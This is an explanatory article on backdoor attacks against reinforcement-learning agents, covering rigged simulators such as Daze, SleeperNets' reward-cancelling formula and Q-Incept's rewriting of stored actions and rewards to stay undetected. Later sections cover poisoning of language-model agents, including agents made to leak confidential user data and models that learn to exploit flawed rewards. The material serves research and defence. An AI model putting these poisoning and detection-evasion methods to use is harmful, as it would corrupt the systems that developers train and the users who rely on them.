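# Reward-free backdoor attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

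## How reinforcement-learning agents learn, and what a backdoor in one is

A backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles and game-playing programs. Because trial and error on real machines is slow and sometimes dangerous, they do much of the training in simulators, often ones that somebody else wrote.

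Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, planted a backdoor in a small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot. Its task was to cross an intersection after a second robot had cleared it. The second robot stopped at the edge for a random time, then drove straight on or turned right with equal probability. Normally, the Turtlebot waited and then crossed. When the researchers hung a foam plus sign in front of its camera, it accelerated and drove into the other robot. They had trained its control program in a simulator they had rigged using an attack called Daze. The simulator could not read or change the rewards.

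### States, rewards and values

The agent is the program that picks the actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. A state is the full situation at one moment, which here means where both robots are and how they are moving. The Turtlebot's agent receives only an observation of the state, a stack of eight depth-camera images, each 84 by 84 pixels. The agent needs a stack of recent images because a single one would not show which way the other robot is heading. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this stacking as the simplest remedy for an observation that leaves out part of the state. In papers on backdoors, "state" mostly means whatever the agent observes, so a "triggered state" is an observation with the cue added. The foam sign, for example, changes the camera image without moving either robot.

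An action in this task is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, the target speeds of the left and right wheels. After each action the environment moves to a next state. This step is called a transition, and it may be partly random. The agent receives a reward with each transition. The Turtlebot earns 20 points for each metre of progress and 200 for reaching the far side. It loses 5 points for every time step it spends in the intersection before the other robot has crossed, another 5 for every step within 0.6 metres of that robot, and 100 for a collision. An episode is one complete run of the task, which ends when the Turtlebot reaches the far side, when there is a collision, or after 1,000 steps.

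The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which is enough to make the shorter route better.

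To compare actions, the agent needs to know what each is worth over the long run. The value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. It splits into two parts:

Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The value of the next state is in turn the return the agent can expect from there.

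An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the two parts of Q compare. Suppose the Turtlebot is at the edge while the other robot is still waiting, γ is 0.99, and the small reward for progress and the penalty for closeness can be ignored. If the Turtlebot drives in, it loses 5 points on each of ten steps and 100 on the eleventh, when it crashes. The immediate reward is −5, the next state is worth about −135, and Q is about −138. If it waits, the immediate reward is 0. If the 200 points for crossing then arrive 100 steps later, the next state is worth about 74 and Q is about 73. The two actions differ by 5 points in immediate reward but by more than 200 in value. Nearly all of the difference in value comes from the second term, which depends on where the action leads. Someone who controls the transitions but not the rewards can therefore still change an action's value.

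An agent does not know these values at first. In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, it keeps an estimate for each action and corrects the estimate after every transition. It takes the reward it just received, adds γ times its highest estimate for any action in the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The agent can only correct estimates for actions it has tried, so it has to explore. Agents commonly take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Exploration also matters to an attacker, because an agent that never tries the target action, the one the attacker wants in triggered states, cannot learn that the action is rewarded.

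### From tables to networks

When a task has few states, the agent can store its estimates in a table with one entry for each state and action. Correcting one entry does not change the others, and under suitable conditions the entries converge to the true values. A table is impractical for the Turtlebot's task. Each observation contains 56,448 pixel values, so the agent will almost never see the same one twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that uses the same parameters for all states, so a correction made after one observation also changes the estimates for many others.

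Because of this sharing, the attacker can show the trigger in a small fraction of the training steps and rely on the network to extend the response to views in which the trigger never appeared during training. But the response can also spread to states without the trigger, where it would hurt ordinary performance and give the attack away. Sharing also makes proofs harder to apply, because a theorem about the best possible policy in a poisoned environment does not by itself establish what a network trained there will do. Murphy recounts a classic example with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is also zero. When a learner with shared parameters is trained on actions that its own policy would not have chosen, those parameters nevertheless grow to infinity.

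Three training algorithms recur in the experiments on backdoors:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate Q and picks the action with the highest estimate. It learns from a store of past transitions and, for stability, computes its learning targets with an older copy of the network.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, using only experience that the current policy has gathered.
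- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions such as wheel speeds by training a policy alongside estimates of Q. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) gives its purpose as limiting the harm from estimates that come out too high.

### The two aims of a backdoor

The attacker wants the agent to take the target action, which for the Turtlebot is full speed on both wheels, in every triggered state, whatever the consequences. The attacker also wants the agent to do its proper job in benign states, which contain no trigger or other change made by the attacker. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, call these aims attack success and attack stealth, and describe them as competing. Either aim is easy to achieve without the other. An agent that always drives at full speed takes the target action in every triggered state but is useless for its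 job, while an agent that hasn't been tampered with does its job but ignores the foam sign.

The attacker's two aims are success and stealth. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the poisoned agent's policy, and π the policy of an agent trained in the same way without interference. When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the attack succeeds if the error 1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability of doing anything other than the target action, is close to zero on average over the states s. When actions are continuous, the error is the expected distance between the chosen action and a⁺. The attack is stealthy if the values of s under π⁺ and π are close on average, with both computed in the benign task, which is the task the victim means to train for. The victim is the person or organisation training the agent, who does not know of the attack.

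Other papers set a stricter standard for stealth than equal value. *UNIDOOR* (2025), a framework for attacks of this kind, requires the poisoned agent's decisions to be indistinguishable from a clean agent's when no trigger is present. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, likewise has the poisoned policy mimic a clean one on ordinary inputs. Equal value is a weaker requirement because two policies can earn the same return through different actions. For example, a poisoned Turtlebot might approach the intersection along a slightly different line and score as well as a clean one, so a victim who compared only the scores would not notice the difference.

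*BehaviorGuard* distinguishes instant triggers, which are present in one observation, from sequential ones, which are a pattern over several steps or a particular way another agent behaves. Some attacks install a whole alternative policy that the trigger activates, while those in *SleeperNets*, *UNIDOOR* and the Daze paper use one fixed target action for each trigger.

Experimenters use two numbers to report how well an attack meets its aims. One is the attack success rate, which is how often the trained agent takes the target action in triggered states. This is easy to count when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Wheel speeds will almost never match the target exactly, so in their Daze experiments Rathbun and colleagues count an action as a success if every component is within 0.2 of the target. For the Turtlebot, that means both wheels at 0.8 or above. The rate is informative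 only if the reader also knows how the agent acts without the trigger. In Rathbun and colleagues' second robot task, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, and the target action combines full forward speed with a sharp left turn. The robot drove forward with or without the trigger, so only the turning is evidence of a backdoor.

Benign return is the total reward the poisoned agent earns on the benign task without the trigger. Interpreting it also requires a clean agent for comparison, preferably several, because training runs that differ only in their random numbers can end with quite different scores.

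The poisoning rate is the share of training steps at which the attacker shows the trigger, and it is used to measure how much of the training the attack disturbs. The Turtlebot trained for two million steps at a rate of 1 percent, so the plus sign was in view for about 20,000 steps. An attack with a lower rate is harder to notice. However, the rate can understate the disturbance because it includes only the steps that show the trigger, and some attacks, such as Daze, alter other steps as well.

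### What does not count as a backdoor

An attacker can also make an agent misbehave without tampering with its training. In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a change to a trained agent's inputs that makes it take a bad action. This looks like a backdoor, because in both cases something odd appears in the camera image and the robot does something harmful. But an evasion attacker has to find a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and the action first, then manipulates the training so that the trigger causes the action. One can tell the two apart by testing a clean agent trained on the same task. If it also drives into the intersection when it sees the foam sign, the sign has exposed an ordinary weakness.

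Other attackers interfere with training to make the agent perform badly everywhere, or to make it follow a policy of their choosing at all times. Such an agent fails the second aim of a backdoor attack, and the victim has a good chance of discovering the damage in routine tests before the agent goes into use. A backdoored agent passes those tests as long as none of them includes the trigger.

A harder case is an agent that errs in a rare state because it never learned how to act there. Suppose a robot is trained in a simulator that nobody has tampered with but that contains only flat walls. It later meets a hanging lamp and drives straight on into the intersection. The robot performs normally except when this one object sets off a dangerous action. If it accelerates every time it meets the lamp, it will even have a high attack success rate, with the lamp treated as the trigger and acceleration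 as the target action. Tests on the trained robot may not distinguish this error from a backdoor.

The two robots act as they do for different reasons. The robot that fails at the lamp has a poor estimate of the return its actions would bring there, because its training never covered that situation, and practice with lamps in an unrigged simulator should correct it. The Turtlebot correctly learned that accelerating at the sight of the plus sign led to the higher return in the rigged simulator, so more training there should strengthen the habit. Retraining each robot from scratch with different random numbers should also distinguish the two. The first robot might then stop or swerve at the lamp, because nothing in its training fixed the response, while a new Turtlebot trained in the same rigged simulator should learn the attacker's action again.

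A trigger may also appear naturally in the benign task. The agent then gathers some unpoisoned experience of triggered states, which pulls its estimates away from what the attacker wants. The proofs in *SleeperNets* assume that this never happens, but Rathbun and colleagues add that an attack can still work in practice if natural triggers are rare enough during training.

A simulator's author could also leave out a hazard on purpose, so that every agent trained in it is unprepared for that hazard. This sabotage would be difficult to prove. It would not be an action-level backdoor, because the author chooses the state in which the agent goes wrong but doesn't control what the agent does there.

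## What the attacker can see and change when rewards are out of reach

A simulator's author can do more than leave hazards out, because the simulator receives every action the agent chooses and produces every state the agent observes. Rewards, however, can be computed outside the simulator. In the threat model for Daze, Rathbun and colleagues assume that the simulator receives an action and returns the next state, and that the victim's own code then computes a reward from that state and passes it to the training algorithm.

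At each step, the rigged simulator holds the true state and receives the agent's chosen action. It can execute a different action, move to a different next state, or alter the observation before returning it. The simulator's author cannot read the rewards, because no input to the simulator shows how many points a step earned, or write them, because the simulator does not output a reward. The agent's network, the training algorithm and the discount factor also stay with the victim, so the simulator can only test how the agent acts in a particular state by returning that state and waiting for the next action.

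An attacker with write access to the rewards can reward the agent for taking the target action. Read access lets the attacker find out which actions lead to high returns and fit the attack to the task, as SleeperNets and Q-Incept do. Not all earlier attacks need both kinds of access, although Rathbun and colleagues describe both as necessary for them. TrojDRL, one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning, overwrites the reward with a fixed number, so it does not need to read the original. But according to Rathbun and colleagues in *SleeperNets*, its successor, BadRL, requires the attacker to have full access to the victim's task to work out where the target action would do the most harm.

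An attacker who writes a general-purpose simulator knows nothing about the task in advance, so the same rigged version has to work for both a warehouse arm and a vehicle at an intersection. The attack also has to stay stealthy on every task, including on real machines.

An attacker who only supplies the simulator is also limited to an inner-loop attack, which must act at each step without seeing later ones. If the simulator shows the trigger at step 40 and the episode goes wrong at step 60, it cannot go back and change step 40. It can keep a record of everything so far, including earlier episodes. In an outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the episode ends, then reads the stored steps and chooses which to alter before the agent learns from them. Rathbun and colleagues argue in *SleeperNets* that the two approaches require the same access, but in the Daze paper they say that an outer-loop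 attack calls for a more invasive attacker, often one with malware that reads the training machine's memory. These claims concern different attackers. Someone who has already broken into the training machine can use either approach, but someone who only supplies the simulator cannot reach the stored episodes.

The discussion so far covers what passes through the simulator's interface. A malicious simulator running on the victim's computer could also search memory for the rewards or replace the function that computes them. Rathbun and colleagues consider reward tampering infeasible from within a simulator. That is reasonable for a simulator on a separate server, but too strong for a library that the victim loads into the training program. The attacker still has a reason to stay within the interface, because a physics simulator that altered another program's variables would look malicious even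 to a reviewer who knew nothing about machine learning.

### When the simulator really returns only states

Rathbun and colleagues say that two widely used physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, receive actions and return states while rewards are computed elsewhere. MuJoCo's documentation supports this for its main function, mj_step, which calculates accelerations from the current state and controls, then advances the state and the clock by one time step. It does not calculate a reward. The Turtlebot experiment illustrates the same division in PyBullet. The researchers built the intersection in the simulator but had to define the reward themselves, because a physics engine has no rule about who should cross first.

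Even with a physics engine, part of the reward calculation can run during the simulation step. OpenAI's *API reference* for an older Python interface to MuJoCo describes an optional function that users can attach to that step, and suggests using it for rewards that depend on earlier states. This leaves intermediate results of the reward calculation in the simulator's state, where a rigged interface could read them.

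Rewards are within reach of an attacker who writes a packaged environment, because the package supplies them and its writer can read and change them. In Gym, a common toolkit for reinforcement learning, a single call returns the observation, the reward and a signal that the episode has ended. Similarly, the supplier of an Atari game also supplies the score.

Rathbun and colleagues ran all nine of their tasks, including the two robot tasks, through the interface of Gymnasium, Gym's successor. Their attack did not use the rewards, although a malicious developer of those packages could have. The experiments are good evidence that an attacker can do without rewards, but they do not show how often victims keep rewards out of a simulator's reach. This separation is most plausible when a team defines its own task on top of a physics engine, as robotics groups often do.

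### False states and true rewards

Even when the victim's code computes the reward, it relies on data from the simulator. For example, the code needs the robot's position to award the Turtlebot its 20 points per metre of progress. Suppose a rigged simulator reports the robot half a metre closer to the far side than it is whenever the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, and the code awards 10 points. At the next step the simulator reports the true position, so the robot appears to have moved backwards. But the formula counts negative progress as zero, so the agent keeps the 10 points.

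If the formula deducted points for moving backwards, the agent would lose nearly all of this gain. It would gain 10 points and lose 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is worth 9.9 points now, so the net gain is only 0.1. An attacker who knows the formula can choose a lie that earns a large reward, such as a false report that the robot has reached the far side, which is worth 200 points.

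This attacker never edits the rewards but can influence them by changing what happens in the environment. It still makes sense to call the attack reward-free if every reward is the one the victim's formula gives for what actually happened. Rathbun and colleagues use the same criterion. They describe the alterations that mark triggered and dazed states as superficial, so that the victim's code still computes rewards from the transitions that really took place, including those the attacker caused. For example, if Daze executes a random action and the Turtlebot hits the other robot, the 100-point penalty is for a collision that did happen in the simulator.

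An attacker who cannot see the reward formula cannot be certain of meeting this condition. Suppose the victim's code estimated the distance to the other robot from the depth image instead of using reported positions. The code might then count a plus sign close to the camera as an obstacle and deduct 5 points each time the trigger appeared. The attacker would have changed the rewards by accident, so the attack would no longer be strictly reward-free, although the penalty would not by itself favour the target action because it would be the same for every action.

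### What an attacker can guess about the task

A simulator's author may infer much about the rewards without seeing them. A benchmark name such as Hopper-v5 identifies a published task whose reward formula anyone can look up. In a custom task, the victim has to load a robot and a scene, which can hint at the goal. If the scene includes a ball on a plate, for example, the goal is probably to keep the ball there.

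Episode endings give further clues because the victim's program has to request a restart after each one. In Rathbun and colleagues' ball-carrying task, an episode ends when the ball leaves the plate or the time runs out, so every early restart means the agent failed. At the intersection, a restart alone is ambiguous because both a collision and a successful crossing end the episode. A simulator that recorded the state before each restart could still count each kind of ending. As training went on, crossings would become more common and collisions rarer, suggesting that the victim rewards crossings.

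An attacker who knows the task might guess that collisions are bad, but not whether the penalty is 10 points or 100. That would be enough for some attacks, because an attacker who knows which states are bad can send the agent into them when it doesn't take the action the attacker wants. Such an attack doesn't need read access, which means seeing the actual rewards, but it does depend on knowing the task, whereas Daze is meant to work without any access to the rewards or knowledge of the task.

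Agents for competitive games often train against policies that someone else has written, so an attacker can supply the opponent. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) built such an opponent, which plants a backdoor using only legal moves. They call the attack SCAB, for supply-chain backdoor. The opponent normally plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger. If the victim's agent responds with the four moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, so the agent earns more points. Otherwise, the opponent goes back to playing well.

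The opponent has no access to the victim's observations, rewards or network. It infers the victim's moves from changes in its own view of the game. However, the attacker trained its losing policy beforehand on the game's reward, and the opponent tracks its own score to decide when it has lost enough. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent can learn from its own score most of what it would learn by reading the victim's rewards.

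How well the attack works depends on the game and the network. In the Atari game Boxing, an agent with a memory of earlier steps responded to 91.3 percent of the triggers. When the opponent used 30 percent of its steps for triggers, the agent's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1. In Pong, an agent without such a memory responded to only 34.4 percent. Its return against an ordinary opponent was 15.3, compared with 18.9 for a clean agent, so the attack also visibly weakened its normal play. Another weakness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the opponent needs extra code to track its score and switch between policies, and a plain neural network would not contain that code.

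Rathbun and colleagues call Daze the first and only reward-free backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. If "reward-free" covers every attack made without access to the victim's rewards, SCAB is an earlier example. The claim is easier to defend if the term covers only attacks in which the attacker also knows nothing about the task and receives no score of its own.

### Supplying a finished policy

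An attacker who supplies an already trained agent doesn't need to alter the victim's rewards or rig a simulator, because the victim does no training. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) consider a malicious developer who trains a policy for a two-player game and gives it to a user. The developer first trains one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. At each step, the losing policy receives c − R, where R is the game's normal reward and c is a negative constant that penalises every extra step. The developer then writes a program that switches from the winning to the losing policy after the trigger, and trains a single network to imitate it. This is meant to hide the switch, since a user could find an explicit "if triggered" branch in a program but not in a network's parameters. In four games, the trigger lowered the backdoored agent's winning rate by 17 to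 37 percent.

The attack does not use the user's rewards, but the developer needs the game's reward to train both policies. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) also assume that the attacker has a simulator of the task and its original reward. Their trigger is a slight disturbance of the system while the policy is in use, such as a motor that is a little out of step. The attacker designs the policy and the trigger together. As long as the policy earns close to the best possible return in the undisturbed task, the algorithm adjusts both to increase the attacker's own reward. When the policy falls short, the algorithm adjusts only the policy, to increase the original reward. The victim receives a policy that passes normal tests but is unusually vulnerable to one disturbance.

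Editing a finished network requires even less access. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes InfrectroRL, in which the attacker downloads a trained policy, changes some of its parameters, and uploads it again under a similar name. The attacker picks one neuron in each layer to form a chain. A chosen pattern of pixels activates the first neuron, the signal passes along the chain, and the last neuron pushes the network towards the target action. The edit takes minutes on a graphics processor and uses no training data. The attacker neither sees nor changes any rewards, so InfrectroRL is literally reward-free. But it works only on victims who use somebody else's parameters. Training from scratch removes the backdoor, whereas a rigged simulator would plant it again in each new agent.

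Vyas and colleagues also present TrojanentRL, which does survive retraining. It replaces the rollout buffer, the part of the training program that stores recent steps until the agent learns from them. The malicious buffer checks for a white pixel in the corner of the image and alters both observations and rewards. Like a rigged simulator, the buffer comes from an outside supplier, but rewards pass through it, so the attacker can change them.

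### The attacks side by side

The table lists the access each attack uses to plant the backdoor, with a dash where it uses none. Every attack also needs someone to show the agent the trigger after training. "Stored" means the attacker alters the record of a step after the agent has acted.

| Attack | Rewards | Observations | Transitions | Executed actions | Model parameters | Knowledge of the task |
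|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | changes | changes | – | changes (optional) | – | none |
| BadRL | changes | changes | – | changes (optional) | – | full access to the task |
| SleeperNets | sees and changes | changes (stored) | – | – | – | learns from the rewards |
| Q-Incept | sees and changes | changes (stored) | – | changes (stored) | – | learns from the rewards |
| TrojanentRL | changes | changes | – | changes (stored) | – | none |
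| SCAB | sees only its own | sees only its own | influences by playing | infers the victim's | – | the game and its reward |
| Daze | – | sees and changes | can hold back a step | sees and changes | – | none |
| BACKDOORL | – | – | – | – | sets all | the game and its reward |
| Policy by Wei and colleagues | – | sees part, during use | disturbs slightly, during use | – | sets all | a simulator and the reward |
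| InfrectroRL | – | – | – | – | changes some | format of the inputs |

An attacker with no access to rewards can still be powerful in other ways. Daze has to replace some of the agent's actions, while TrojDRL in its basic form leaves them alone. An attacker who controls the simulator has extensive power over what happens in it, and Daze uses that power instead of altering rewards.

### Environments for language-model agents

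When reinforcement learning is used to train language models to carry out tasks with software, the supplier of an environment usually controls the reward. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a proposal for making such rewards harder to cheat, describes an environment as a task, a place to act and a reward. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report that outside vendors provide environments to leading Chinese laboratories. They are concerned with flawed environments that teach models to exploit the reward, and do not describe deliberate backdoors. But a malicious vendor who wrote the reward would have write access to it and could reward the target action directly.

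Other attacks on these agents do not tamper with the reward. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) studies models that earn a reward when an automatic checker accepts their answer. The attacker cannot modify the checker but knows what it rewards, and uses this knowledge to design poisoned tasks and add them to the training data. When the trigger is present, the model solves these tasks only if it also produces a harmful response.

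*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no reward. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model working on web pages or with software tools, then train a cheaper model to copy it. The attacker hides a trigger and an instruction in a page or a tool's output. The teacher follows the instruction, and the record of this mistake enters the training data. In a customer-service benchmark, tampering with 5 percent of the teacher's runs produced 200 poisoned examples. Across the paper's poisoning methods, a small number of such examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80 percent success. Later reinforcement learning on task outcomes improved the agent's ordinary performance without removing the backdoor. Like a simulator's author, the attacker controls only part of the environment, but the victim's model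 learns the harmful action by copying it rather than by seeking reward.

An attacker can also act before reinforcement learning begins. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 percent of a language model's pretraining text. After further training on clean data, the largest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92 percent of the time when the trigger was present.

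### Other uses of "reward-free"

In reinforcement-learning theory, reward-free exploration means gathering information about an environment before anyone has specified a reward. The algorithm tries to explore widely enough that it can later compute a good policy for whatever reward function it is given. Reward-free exploration need not involve an attacker or a victim.

*Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from 2021, combines this kind of exploration with an attack, but not one that plants a backdoor. The attacker shares an environment with the victim's agent and sees its actions but not its rewards. It first explores, then tries to bring about situations in which the entropy of the agent's policy is as high as possible. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

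H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over all actions a

The entropy of the agent's policy in state s is zero when the agent always takes the same action, and highest when it chooses among all actions with equal probability. The attacker wants high entropy, assuming that an agent with no clear preference is likely to perform badly. A backdoor attacker instead wants entropy close to zero in a triggered state.

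## How attacks that control rewards plant a backdoor

To make an agent take the target action almost every time it sees the trigger, the attacker must make that action worth more than any other in triggered states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and an attacker with write access to rewards controls the immediate reward directly. *Angel or Demon* (2026), which studies how methods for keeping a network able to learn affect backdoors, still describes the ability to alter both states and rewards as a requirement. In its procedure, the attacker shows the trigger, watches which action the agent takes, and typically raises the reward if that is the target action.

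Suppose an agent in a triggered state has two actions. The safe action leads to a state worth 10, and the target action leads to a crash, which is worth 0. Neither action earns an immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The safe action is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the target action is worth 0, so the attacker has to change the rewards by more than 9 points to make the target action worth more.

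### A fixed bonus and penalty

In the attack from *TrojDRL* (2019), the attacker replaces the reward at each poisoned step with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it did anything else. In the example, the target action is worth 1 and the safe action is worth −1 + 9 = 8. The agent still prefers the safe action, so the attack fails.

A larger bonus would work. If the attacker gives a reward of c for the target action and −c for any other, the target action has the higher value when c is greater than −c + 9, so c must exceed 4.5. In general, c must exceed half the gap between the discounted future values of the two actions. An attacker who doesn't know those values cannot tell whether 1, 5 or 50 is enough. A state that gives 1 point at every step forever has a value of 10 when γ is 0.9 but 100 when γ is 0.99. With the higher discount factor, c would have to exceed 49.5.

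The size of the gap also explains why a bonus of 1 was enough in some Atari games. In Breakout, a player can often stand still for several steps without harm, so the available actions have similar values. When Rathbun and colleagues compared TrojDRL with SleeperNets, TrojDRL with a bonus of 1 had an attack success rate of 98.5 percent in Breakout. In Highway Merge, a simple driving task, steering right at the wrong moment can cause a collision that ends the episode, and a bonus of 40 gave a success rate of only 57.2 percent.

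This difficulty is worse for BadRL, because it targets the states where the target action does the most harm, and those states also have the widest gap to overcome. When BadRL used a hand-made trigger instead of its usual optimised one, its success rate in Highway Merge was 0.2 percent.

A very large c can ruin the agent's ordinary behaviour. In Car Racing, when Rathbun and colleagues raised TrojDRL's bonus from 5 to 10, the attack's average success rate rose from 18.1 to 73.0 percent, but the benign return fell from 96.2 to 26.6 percent of a clean agent's. These figures are uncertain because they are averages over three training runs that differed widely.

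Rathbun and colleagues also proved that no fixed bonus works in every task. They constructed two tasks, one for each of the attacker's aims:

- **Attack success.** In a triggered state, the target action earns c and nothing afterwards. The other action loses c but leads to a state in which the agent collects c at every later step. With a large enough discount factor, those later rewards outweigh the penalty. Raising c does not help, because the later rewards in this task are also c.
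- **Attack stealth.** A short and a long path lead to a finish that pays c. The long path passes through one extra state, where the trigger appears with probability β, the poisoning rate. An agent that has learned the target action collects an extra c whenever this happens, so it prefers the long path if γ is greater than 1 − β. With γ at 0.99, a poisoning rate of 2 percent is enough to make it take the detour.

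The proof does not rule out a fixed bonus that works in one task, and an attacker who knows the task well could find one by trial and error. Most of the poisoning rates in the SleeperNets experiments were also far below 2 percent. But a lower rate is enough to cause a detour if the attacker's bonus is larger than the natural reward for finishing, because the agent then gains more from each trigger it meets.

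### SleeperNets cancels the future

A SleeperNets attacker removes the gap instead of trying to outbid it. When the agent takes action a in a triggered state and arrives in state s′, the attacker sets the reward to

R′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if a is the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the value of the next state under the agent's current policy. The agent calculates the action's value by adding γV(s′) to the reward, so the two future-value terms cancel:

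Q = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′) = 1[a = a⁺]

In the example, the attacker sets the reward to 1 − 0 = 1 for the target action and 0 − 9 = −9 for the safe one. Adding the value of the next state to each reward makes the target action worth 1 + 0 = 1 and the safe action worth −9 + 9 = 0. These totals would be the same if the safe action led to a state worth 10,000. The agent still crashes when it takes the target action, but the crash no longer affects its choice.

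The value of a triggered state therefore equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. So a policy earns the highest possible value in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action in them.

This formula alone would damage the agent's ordinary behaviour. Suppose the choice between the two actions comes at a junction. Without the trigger, the junction is worth 9, because the agent takes the safe action. With the trigger it is worth only 1, so an agent that sometimes found the trigger at the junction would learn to avoid going there. To prevent this, the attacker also changes the reward on the step that leads to the triggered state:

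R′ = R − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′)

R is the original reward, s′ is the junction without the trigger, and δ(s′) is the same junction with it. In the example, the attacker adds −0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.2 points, which exactly offsets the lower value of the triggered junction. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, with this correction, every policy has the same value in benign states as in the original task. The best policy in the poisoned task therefore meets both of the attacker's aims, although a network may not learn that policy.

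The proof assumes that the attacker knows the exact value of every state under the current policy. A real attacker has to estimate those values, and SleeperNets does so with rewards from finished episodes. The attacker picks some steps at random and adds up the discounted rewards that followed each one. These estimates are right on average, but an unusually good or bad episode can make one very inaccurate. An inner-loop attacker could not make this calculation in time.

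SleeperNets lets the attacker choose c, the size of both the bonus and the penalty for other actions, and α, the share of the future value to cancel. In Car Racing, with c at 10, the average success rate rose from 22.3 percent when the attacker cancelled none of the future value to 73.7 percent when they cancelled half and 100 percent when they cancelled all of it. In Breakout and in Safety Car, a robot-navigation task, the rate was 100 percent at all three values of α.

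With the best settings for each task, SleeperNets reached 100 percent success in all six tasks that Rathbun and colleagues tried, and its average benign return was at least 96.5 percent of a clean agent's. The method's main weakness is that the false rewards can be very large. In the example, the attacker gives the safe action a reward of −9, and the size of this penalty grows with the value of the state that the action leads to.

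### Q-Incept rewrites what the agent did

Large false rewards are easy to catch. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, try to avoid detection by changing the rewards as little as possible. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, impose the stricter condition that every false reward must stay within the range of rewards that occur naturally in the task. In the Atari game Q\*bert, natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A victim could flag every reward outside the natural range without any false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a narrow range, which would erase most of the attacker's changes even if nobody suspected an attack.

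If the rewards in the two-action example have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can at most give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the safe one. The target action then has a value of 1 and the safe action a value of 9, so both TrojDRL and SleeperNets fail. A stronger version of TrojDRL, in which the attacker sometimes forces the agent to take the target action during training, also fails because it gives the agent more experience of the crash without reducing the reward lost by crashing.

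The Q-Incept attacker changes the agent's record of its own actions. Suppose the agent is at the junction without the trigger, takes the safe action and arrives in the state worth 10. After the episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation, replaces the safe action with the target action, and raises the reward to 1. The agent learns from a record in which it saw the trigger, took the target action and arrived safely, so it has no reason to expect a crash. The target action now appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, while the safe action is worth 0 + 9 = 9.

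The attacker also uses steps where the agent took some other action and the outcome was poor. On these steps, the attacker adds the trigger, leaves the action unchanged and lowers the reward to the minimum, so the agent associates ignoring the trigger with a bad outcome. In both cases the attacker also adjusts the reward on the preceding step, as in SleeperNets, but keeps it within the natural range.

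This method depends on knowing which steps went well. The attacker trains a separate network on the victim's recorded states, actions and rewards, using the same algorithm as DQN, to produce an estimate Q̂ of each action's value. The attacker then scores each stored step:

F(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − average Q̂ over the states and actions that the agent encounters

The score is strongly positive when a step went unusually well and strongly negative when it went unusually badly. The attacker is most likely to poison steps whose scores are far from zero in either direction, but replaces the action only where the score is positive. Q̂ is little better than random at first, so the attacker poisons nothing in the first 4 to 10 percent of training, while Q̂ improves.

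Rathbun and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of this attack, no action in a triggered state is worth more than the target action. The proof allows ties because the bonus in this version can be no larger than the amount the attacker can take back from the preceding reward. If that reward is already at its minimum, there is no bonus, and both actions in the example are worth 9. The practical attack avoids these ties by always setting the reward to the highest or lowest value observed so far. Rathbun and colleagues found that this worked better than the idealised rule and left the agent's return at a similar level.

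They tested the attacks on seven tasks with rewards limited to the natural range. At the higher of two poisoning rates, Q-Incept reached 100 percent success in five of them. The limit especially weakened SleeperNets in Highway Merge. With unrestricted rewards, it had succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, but with restricted rewards it succeeded 1.5 percent of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 10 percent. All rewards in that task are positive, so the attacker could not impose a real penalty. In Breakout, where single actions matter little, all three attacks still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time.

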